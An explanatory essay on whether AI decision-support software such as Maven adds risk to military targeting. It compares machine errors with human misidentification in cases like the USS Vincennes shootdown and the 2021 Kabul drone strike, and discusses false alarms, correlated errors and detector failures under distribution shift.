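# Human and machine error in military command: does AI advice add new risks?

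## What AI advice is, and what would count as an added risk

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a military user an assessment or recommendation, which the user may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to find vehicles in satellite images, sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. The main American one is the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence and target management on a single screen. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations, mostly by region) uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported in October that the Marine Corps had opened it to all its commands. Officers made fatal errors of judgement long before they had such software. People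 disagree about whether it makes these errors rarer or more common, and whether it adds new ones.

In a hypothetical case, an officer is on watch in a warship's operations room at night when an aircraft approaches and does not answer the radio. With only human staff to advise her, a radar operator reads out its speed and height, another sailor reports what its transponder is sending, and someone remembers that the morning's intelligence brief warned of an attack. The officer has perhaps three minutes to decide whether the aircraft is hostile. An error could kill the passengers of an airliner she mistakes for an attacker, or her own crew if she mistakes an attacker for a harmless aircraft.

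In a second version of the case, a screen labels the aircraft "probable hostile" and recommends that the ship engage. The aircraft is the same, and the evidence is mostly the same, because the software draws on the ship's own radar and the same intelligence. But the officer now has an extra opinion, which reached her before she had finished forming her own, and she cannot question the software as she would a sailor. She may follow the recommendation when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). The question is whether the people in the aircraft and on the ship are safer with the screen than without it.

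### From the sensor to the strike

Most targeting decisions take longer than hers and involve many more people. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' joint manual on targeting, divides the process into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the strike. The phases overlap and repeat, but a target generally goes from a sensor to an analyst, onto a list, and then to a lawyer, the commander and the crew that fires.

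The process starts with more images than analysts can look at. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the firm's images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses the figure to explain why the Pentagon wanted help. At this stage, AI helps by detecting objects. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise things from large sets of example images, put a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Data fusion then joins video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the Maven installation at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the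 project, said that staffs used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data.

Analysts then build the case for each target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes two checks that follow. In vetting, the national intelligence agencies help verify the intelligence behind the target. In validation, the staff check whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Targets that pass go on a joint target list or a restricted target list, while a separate no-strike list holds places that forces may not attack. The staff then rank the targets and send the ranking to the commander.

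AI can do some of this ranking. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an illustrative case in which software gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the civilian harm from a strike. For a chosen target, Maven can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons to strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time.

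A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, found few concrete signs that states intend to let software decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, but a lawyer who weighs the software's estimate of civilian harm is still relying on the software. Once the commander approves the list, orders go out, crews plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the damage, again with Maven's help.

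Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose, came later, and accounts of their role differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Anthropic's Claude, the model then used in Maven, as an interface that connects the other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described a larger role. In remarks that CSIS cites, he said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, find patterns in thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Later official plans fit his account better. The Department of War's June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, announced AI agents that scan intelligence continuously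 and give commanders options "within seconds". It adds that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own.

Because each stage uses the previous stage's output, an early mistake can look like an established fact by the time it reaches the commander. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, makes this point in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, noting that several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws, build on one another's output.

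Some kinds of AI advice are easier to check than others. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts military decision support into situational awareness (mapping forces, spotting anomalies), planning and execution (choosing artillery targets, generating courses of action) and prediction (early warning of war, the odds that a plan will succeed). An analyst can check a box drawn around a tank against the photograph, but can't check a forecast of the enemy's next move until the move comes. Probasco and colleagues argue that some of the uncertainty in such forecasts would remain with any amount of data, as it does with the next toss of a fair coin. The watch officer's screen mixes these kinds of advice, since "aircraft" is a description and "hostile" is partly a prediction of what the pilot is about to do.

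### Advice and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

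That reasoning works for a false identification, but less well when the software fails to flag a real attacker. People can then die without anyone accepting the software's advice, because the officer is attending to something else. A ranked list similarly draws attention away from whatever is at the bottom. Blanchard and Bruun themselves note that a system for prioritising targets influences which ones its user sees at all.

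The same machine can also both advise and act on its own. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. American policy still depends on the distinction between advising and acting. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that only advises.

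### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is judging something hostile when it is not, and a miss is failing to recognise something hostile. Anyone who has to sort uncertain evidence into two categories will make both kinds of error, and can usually make fewer of one by accepting more of the other.

Wolf shows how with an invented example. A system scores people on traits that tend to go with membership of an armed group. Someone who shows every trait has a 99 per cent probability of being a fighter, but only half of the fighters show every trait. If the commander flags only people who show every trait, one flagged person in a hundred is a civilian, and half of the fighters are missed. If the commander lowers the threshold to 90 per cent of the traits, the system flags more fighters but also more civilians. Changing the threshold makes the software no better or worse, and somebody may have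 made that change long before the officer at the screen sees a recommendation.

Better evidence, for instance from a sharper sensor, can reduce both misses and false alarms. Telling such an improvement from a shifted threshold requires both error rates. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* reports that the country's Avengers software identifies 70 per cent of enemy military equipment in real time, from more than 100,000 video streams a month. That leaves the other 30 per cent for people to find or miss. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, and the 70 per cent figure alone doesn't show how well the software tells enemy equipment from everything else, because a program that marked every vehicle on the road as Russian would identify 100 per cent of the Russian ones.

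False-alarm rates also come in two forms, which can differ widely. Wolf's one in a hundred is the share of flagged people who are civilians, while engineers often quote the share of harmless cases that the system flags. Suppose a system wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless contacts and finds 90 per cent of hostile ones. Among 10,000 harmless contacts and 100 hostile ones, it will raise 100 false alarms and 90 correct warnings, so more than half of its warnings will be wrong.

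### Measuring the difference

Added risk is the harm expected with AI advice minus the harm expected from the same force doing the same job without it. Without it, a tired staff works with radios and printouts and makes mistakes of its own. If the difference is negative, the advice reduces risk. "The same job" means the same mission, such as guarding a strait for a month. The number of decisions can differ, because one of the main reasons for buying the software is to judge more contacts in the time available.

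The comparison needs at least the error rate, with false alarms and misses counted separately, and the number of decisions. The number of decisions matters as much as the error rate, since a low rate over many decisions can do more damage than a high rate over a few.

Risk also depends on how often two judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two officers each take one harmless contact in ten for an enemy. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same contact once in a hundred times, so requiring both to agree before the ship fires removes nine in ten of the false alarms that one officer alone would raise. If they always go wrong on the same contacts, the rule removes none. Mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. An officer who checks the software against the same data that misled it is likely to share its mistake.

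The remaining quantity is the chance that someone catches an error before it does harm. Wolf calls the share of the software's false alarms that the operator catches the "detection rate", and describes two ways of catching them. The operator can check whether the result seems right given the data the software used, or can bring in evidence the software never had. Fresh evidence is the better protection against correlated errors. But an officer who would have disagreed with the machine can't catch its error if there is no time to look, or if the officer's post no longer exists. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. The smaller cell saves a great deal of labour, but it also leaves far fewer people who could notice an error.

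Some invented figures show how the quantities combine. They cover only false alarms, and the last column is the number of harmless contacts the force attacks.

| | Harmless contacts judged | False-alarm rate | Share caught | Attacked in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without AI | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| With AI, same workload | 100 | 2% | 80% | 0.4 |
| With AI, ten times the workload | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4 |
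| The same, but checkers share the software's errors | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |

With the workload unchanged, the advice cuts the harm by more than half. At ten times the workload, each decision is still safer than it was without AI, but the force attacks four harmless contacts instead of one. If the checkers share the software's errors at that workload, the risk per decision returns to its level without AI and the total harm is ten times as high. A full account would also include missed threats and the lives saved by quicker detection. It should record who bears the harm as well, because a count of deaths alone would show no added risk from a system that saved ten sailors and killed ten airline passengers.

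Defenders of military AI often point out, correctly, that humans err too. This shows that some harm occurs without AI, but not whether less would occur with it. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, went further and called the way the department had always worked "the most risky course of action". Defense One's report of the remark includes no figures from Stanley to support it.

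Readers can't tell from a report of one bad AI recommendation what the staff would have decided without it, or how many human mistakes the same software has prevented. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why these systems must raise more false alarms than people do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists that such tools must support human decisions and never replace them, but accepts that well-designed ones may reduce civilian harm.

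Commanders have a legal reason to compare human and AI-assisted methods. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Wolf reads this duty as covering the choice between a slower human method and a faster one with AI, though planners may weigh the military disadvantage of the slower method. It is hard for them to choose well without knowing which method produces fewer false alarms.

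Outsiders find the comparison hard to make, partly because the US military keeps secret how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria Maven's algorithms aided. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried it for Somalia, where American forces introduced the algorithms in December 2017, and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that AI had reduced it. This result counts against the assumption that AI makes strikes more careful. It is weaker evidence that AI added risk, because the increase could also have come from other changes between the two periods, such as in the rules of engagement or the intensity of the war.

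## How commanders come to see enemies who are not there

One of the most common mistakes officers make without AI is for a crew or headquarters to become convinced that a harmless contact is attacking. The mistake usually develops in the same order. A warning leads people to expect an attack, so when they see something ambiguous, they take it for the attack. They overlook or explain away evidence that doesn't fit. Their colleagues agree, which feels like confirmation even though they heard the same warning. Then they run out of time to check.

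The middle of this sequence is generally called confirmation bias, which means seeking and weighing evidence so that it supports what one already believes. In *Human Biases and Errors*, Kodilkar distinguishes it from the illusion of validity, in which people overrate their own judgement because incoming information agrees with it. Confirmation bias can lead to this illusion, since an officer who has selected supporting evidence will then find that the evidence agrees with their judgement. Scenario fulfilment is a narrower term for interpreting ambiguous or contrary information as evidence of the attack one has been led to expect.

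Sailors were seeing enemies who were not there before they had radar. In October 1904 the Russian Baltic Fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Its officers had heard rumours that Japanese torpedo boats were waiting in European waters, and one evening a Russian repair ship reported that torpedo boats were attacking it. Later that night, near the Dogger Bank, the fleet's searchlights picked out some small vessels, and the gunners opened fire. The vessels were trawlers from Hull. The shells sank one and killed two fishermen. Some also hit the Russian cruiser Aurora, which must have made the battle seem more real. An international commission of admirals concluded the next year that no torpedo boats had been there.

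Commanders have made this mistake even with radar and sonar. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the USS Maddox, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, in bad weather, the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack, with boats on radar and more than 20 torpedoes on sonar. Within days of that report, Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam. Historians generally agree that nobody attacked the ships that night, and that the sonar operators had probably heard the Maddox's own sharp turns. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later found that the agency's analysts had left out most of the intercepted messages that contradicted the reported attack.

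### The USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The best record of the whole sequence is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so Fogarty's team could compare the readings, second by second, with what the crew remembered seeing and saying. But the tapes did not preserve what the captain and his closest advisers did at their own consoles.

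The crew of the Vincennes had good reasons to expect trouble. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. At 10:13 local time the Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery opened fire on the boats, and were still fighting them when the aircraft appeared.

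At 10:17, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away. As it crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The sailor in charge of identification looked at the airline timetable on his console but did not match the radar contact to the flight.

At 10:19 the ship began calling the aircraft on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civilian one, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to listen to the distress channel. The calls also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

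The crew then misidentified the Airbus. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radar signal with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The Airbus sent only Mode III, code 6760, for the whole flight. But at 10:20 the identification supervisor saw Mode II, code 1100, on a separate readout. The Navy associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit. The tactical information coordinator interrogated the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but a crew member still tagged the contact as an F-14 on the large display. In the same minute, one of the ship's two guns jammed. To bring the other gun to bear, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

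At 10:21 the Vincennes told the task force commander that it would fire on the F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. His agreement lent authority to the identification, though he had no usable live data of his own to check it against. About then an officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

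The Airbus was 20 miles from the ship at 10:22. Rogers's air-warfare adviser asked to fire, but Rogers waited because the ship had not detected any radar emissions that might have confirmed the plane was a fighter. The plane was climbing through 10,000 feet.

During the next minute the coordinator called out the aircraft's range whenever the circuit was free, and then reported that it was descending. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report to Rogers as fact. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said afterwards of the men who had reported it. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. At 10:24 two missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, and all 290 people on board died.

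### What Aegis showed and what the crew reported

The tapes and the crew disagree on almost everything that could have distinguished an airliner from an attacker.

| | Recorded Aegis data | The crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Often about 7,800 feet, descending |
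| Speed at launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | No finding | F-14 |

Some of the entries in the right-hand column come from memory, which later events may have altered. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traced to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

According to the investigation, the computer did not recognise an airliner, although writers often say that it did and that the crew overruled it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the popular account and cites the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It displayed position, height, speed and transponder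 code, and the crew had to identify the aircraft. Crew members entered both "unknown-assumed enemy" and "F-14". Even the correct code was weak evidence of an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. Fogarty came closest to the popular account when he gave his opinion that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the system's data alone.

The equipment also contributed to the error. The identification supervisor selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but his readout kept interrogating the area around the airfield instead of following the aircraft. A military aircraft on the ground there may have replied, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal unusually far. If so, the Mode II code was a true reading that the supervisor attached to the wrong aircraft. The large screens Rogers used could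 not show altitude in real time, so anyone checking whether the contact was climbing had to look at a smaller display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that after the investigation, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

The coordinator reported a descent while his console showed a climb, which is harder to explain. Fogarty asked two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and one of them suggested scenario fulfilment, in which a man certain that he was watching an F-14 attack unconsciously made the data fit. This is plausible, but the medical officers arrived only after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator might simply have called out falling ranges, which his listeners mistook for altitudes, or mixed up the two numbers on his screen.

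Some later analysts blame a change of track number. The ship first reported the Airbus as track 4474 and then as 4131. At 10:22 an operator briefly called up the old number, which by then belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. A crew member who did the same would have read out that aircraft's speed and height instead of the Airbus's. The investigation did not establish which account is right, and more than one may be.

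The senior officers also disagreed about whether the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably had not settled the issue, because the aircraft was still approaching, was silent, and could have attacked from 13,000 feet.

The crew's version was also the first the public heard. Crowe initially announced that the aircraft had been diving, that it was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and that it was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which showed that all three were wrong.

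### The Kabul strike, 29 August 2021

An American strike cell in Kabul made a mistake similar to the Vincennes crew's, though it had eight hours rather than seven minutes. On 26 August 2021, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, attacked the crowds at Kabul's airport during the American evacuation, killing 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. U.S. Central Command (2021) said it received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the American strike. One of the most frequent details was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

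At 8:52 on the morning of 29 August a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the command associated with ISIS-K, and a man there handed over a computer bag. As many as six drones were watching. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, but his errands now looked like preparations for an attack. The strike cell, a targeting team in Qatar, took note of the bag because the attacker at the airport had used a computer bag too. At about 11:20 the men unloaded bags and jugs at a building that housed an aid organisation, just as intelligence came in that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon they loaded the car with what the cell took for explosives; The New York Times later concluded that the cargo was containers of water. At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. Two minutes later a missile hit it, killing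 ten civilians, seven of them children.

The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he thought it reasonable to take an interest in the car and did not think the intelligence itself had failed. In his view, the mistake was tying the intelligence to that particular house and car. ISIS-K launched rockets from the compound less than 24 hours later, which fits this reading.

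The crews operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat, which made it harder for anyone to object. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that video shows a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, but that nobody noticed the child at the time. The fireball was much larger than a single missile should have caused, which suggested that the car was full of explosives and seemed to prove the cell right. The command later decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

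General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, told reporters that the strike had not been rushed, but that there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life" of who used the place and what they normally did. Both statements can be true. Eight hours of video gave the cell many more ambiguous events to interpret, but very little information about who Ahmadi was.

Outsiders can't test Said's diagnosis in detail because his report, for which he interviewed 29 people, is classified. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* notes that the Pentagon's official fact sheet ran to a single page. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union came to much the same view as Said after reading the command's own first investigation, which had been released. In the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, she said that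 personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality".

### How much evidence is enough

Both crews had been warned by real events, and an officer who has good reason to expect an attack should need less further evidence before acting. Decision theory gives a rule for how much less. Let p be the chance that a contact is an enemy, judged before looking at the contact itself. The officer should call it hostile only if the evidence favours "hostile" by at least this ratio:

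((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Evidence favours "hostile" by 9 to 1 if an enemy is nine times as likely as a harmless contact to produce it. The rule comes from comparing the expected losses from the officer's two choices. The expected loss from calling the contact hostile is the chance that it is harmless times the loss from a false alarm, and the expected loss from calling it harmless is the chance that it is hostile times the loss from a miss. The threshold is the point at which the two expected losses are equal.

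If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an officer who initially puts the probability that a contact is hostile at p = 0.1 should fire only when the evidence favours "hostile" by more than 9 to 1. At p = 0.5, the threshold is only 1 to 1. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at p = 0.1 falls to 3 to 1. At p = 0.5, the officer should then fire even when the evidence favours "harmless", as long as it does so by less than 3 to 1. An officer can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still attack many harmless contacts.

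The two possible mistakes on 3 July could have killed very different numbers of people. If Rogers had expected a hit to kill 37 people, as on the Stark, and had known that an airliner carried 290, counting every life equally would have raised his threshold almost eightfold, to about 8 to 1 at p = 0.5 and about 70 to 1 at p = 0.1. But his instructions encouraged a lower threshold. After the Stark, the Navy had stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at, and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their own people.

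Reasonable officers could also have disagreed about p. The Department of Defense investigation counted 150 radio challenges by American ships in the Gulf in the month before the shootdown. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, which made an airliner seem very unlikely. But more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the region, and the ships had no reason to challenge most of them. An Iranian military aircraft was also not necessarily an attacker, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February. On the other hand, Iranian fighters had flown during a clash with American forces in April, and the Vincennes was in another clash at the time.

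Disputes of this kind concern the threshold, whereas bias affects the strength of the evidence that the officer compares with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a steady climb favours "airliner" by 3 to 1 and a steady descent favours "attacker" by 3 to 1. A crew that mistakes the climb for a descent overstates the odds of an attack by a factor of nine, the same change as raising p from 0.1 to 0.5. If the warning caused the misreading, the crew has counted the warning twice, once correctly in p and again in the altitude.

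Repetition can make evidence seem stronger than it is. Four independent reports that each favour "hostile" by 3 to 1 together favour it by 81 to 1. If the other three people are only repeating the first, the combined evidence is still 3 to 1. On the Vincennes, three others supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that belief independently.

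One way to tell a low threshold from a bias is to show the same contact to people who are not in the same fight. If they read the same altitude but would hold fire, the disagreement is about the threshold. A different altitude reading would mean that somebody has misread the data. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was close to such a test. Its crew saw the aircraft climbing, and its captain judged that it was not a threat and turned his attention elsewhere. The Sides had a somewhat easier judgment to make, because the aircraft was not flying straight at it and the ship had no gunboats to deal with.

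A threshold can also be too high. In the autumn of 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. A partial mobilisation that spring had been expensive, and no war had followed. Because p looked low and a false alarm looked expensive, it was right under the formula to require strong evidence.

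Strong evidence then arrived. Egyptian and Syrian troops massed at the front lines, and the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families home. But the analysts read the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the paper on. On 5 October the intelligence directorate still rated war as improbable, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next day. The high threshold was defensible, but treating each new sign as part of the exercise was confirmation bias, this time towards expecting peace.

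### How often people misidentify

No one has a good figure for how often officers mistake harmless people for enemies. The available counts cover only mistakes in cases that ended badly. Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, reviewed more than a thousand incidents in which military operations killed civilians. He found two main kinds of mistake: forces did not realise that civilians were present, or they took civilians for combatants. According to the figure usually quoted from his work, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian-harm incidents that American forces caused in Afghanistan.

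Other counts differ from Lewis's. Azmat Khan of The New York Times reviewed the Pentagon's own assessments of civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and found that the military had cited misidentification in only 4 per cent of them. At the sites she visited, she judged it a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. Some of the gap between her figures and Lewis's must come from the different wars, since soldiers on patrol in Afghanistan faced different decisions from aircrews over Mosul. But her two figures cover the same air campaign, and the share still depended heavily on who investigated. A military that never sends anyone to the site may go on believing that it killed fighters, and so leave the incident out of its count.

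One advantage of friendly-fire figures is that armies know who their own dead are. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or about 24 per cent. Older estimates for earlier wars were as low as 2 per cent, though Congress's Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1993 that the true share had been much higher. The Gulf War share was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans, so it doesn't show that American troops had become worse at recognising each other. Friendly fire also includes cases where shells or bombs landed in the wrong place and nobody misidentified anything.

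All of these figures are shares of the harm done. Calculating an error rate also requires the number of decisions, including the many in which someone looked at a contact and correctly left it alone. Armed forces seldom record those. The Navy's list of 150 challenges is a rare exception. It includes a false alarm on 8 June 1988, when the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner. The ship fired no shots and nobody died, so a count of deaths would not include the incident.

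The lack of data on human error also makes it hard to compare people with AI. A developer can run an image classifier on 10,000 pictures and publish its rates of false alarms and misses, but nobody has comparable numbers for a watch team at the end of a long night.

### What people do well

In several of these cases, someone noticed the error. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had watched the aircraft climb slowly and concluded that it might be a commercial flight. On the Sides, two crew members recognised a "Haj flight", the sailors' name for the regular Iran Air service out of Bandar Abbas. They had a radar track and a code, and they also knew what usually flew there. An observer on the Sides remembered shouting in the operations room about a commercial aircraft. The officer in charge of the ship's weapons did not recall hearing the identification, and there is no sign that it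 reached the Vincennes before that ship fired its missiles.

People can also treat a missing sign as a reason to wait. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but at that range he held back because his ship had not picked up the fighter radar he expected. The delay lasted little more than a minute and did not save the airliner, but he accepted a greater risk to his own ship by waiting.

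Sometimes the person who raised the alarm comes to doubt it. A few hours after the reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, cabled that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes now looked doubtful. He suggested that freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" might explain them, pointed out that nobody on the destroyer Maddox had seen a boat, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. He still believed the first part of the attack had been real. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day.

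## How machine recommendations go wrong

Officers misread a contact because they expect an attack, are tired, or have a colleague who already misread it. The software that advises them makes errors for other reasons, which depend on the kind of software. An object detector may mislabel a scene unlike any in its training images, a database may hold an outdated record, and a language model may write a sentence that is plausible but false.

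### Object recognition

A detector takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs boxes around the objects it detects, each with a label such as "truck" and a score between 0 and 1. It does this with a neural network, a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. Engineers feed the network images in which people have already marked the objects, and a training program changes the adjustable numbers until the network's answers come close to the people's. The engineers then fix those numbers, so the detector learns nothing further once it is in service.

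The user sees only the boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5, so a camouflaged lorry that scores 0.48 gets no box, just like empty sand. The network scores each video frame separately, so a box can appear and disappear while the object stays still. The journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this flicker distracted the drone analysts who first tried Maven in Somalia. The software was also marking everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

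In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, the computer scientist Thilo Stadelmann explains the basic weakness of neural networks by comparing their training to drawing a curve through 11 points. The curve stays near the true line where the points are close together, but it can swing far away across a gap. It still gives a value there, and nothing about the value shows that it came from a gap. Similarly, Stadelmann points out, a trained network gives an answer for any input. Engineers measure its accuracy on images they held back from training, so the result holds only for images like those.

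Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is given in use. According to *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), even image models built for a particular field may handle some kinds of shift but not others.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book about Project Maven, describes errors by the project's detectors in several countries. In Somalia in 2017 the software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine the detectors struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. The Americans responded by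 collecting more satellite images and getting technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

A detector that learned to use yellow ground as a clue in its training images may miss a man in front of trees, whom a person would still recognise. Camouflage also removes clues, and Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. Working mainly at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, they trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, all without camouflage. They tested it on seven of those kinds, using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards both the right label and a well-placed box around the vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score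 most, to 54.1.

The camouflaged vehicles were generally easy to see, because the photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground. The detector's main trouble was telling similar vehicles apart. Such confusion could be serious in battle, since one of the seven was the Russian T-90 tank and the other six were Western. Stein and colleagues recovered some of the loss by training on extra pictures with camouflage added by an AI image editor, which raised the score to 69.9. Drawing plain black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the trouble was that the detector had not been trained on half-hidden vehicles. The test used only 303 camouflaged images and one type of detector, and the results may not apply to aerial pictures.

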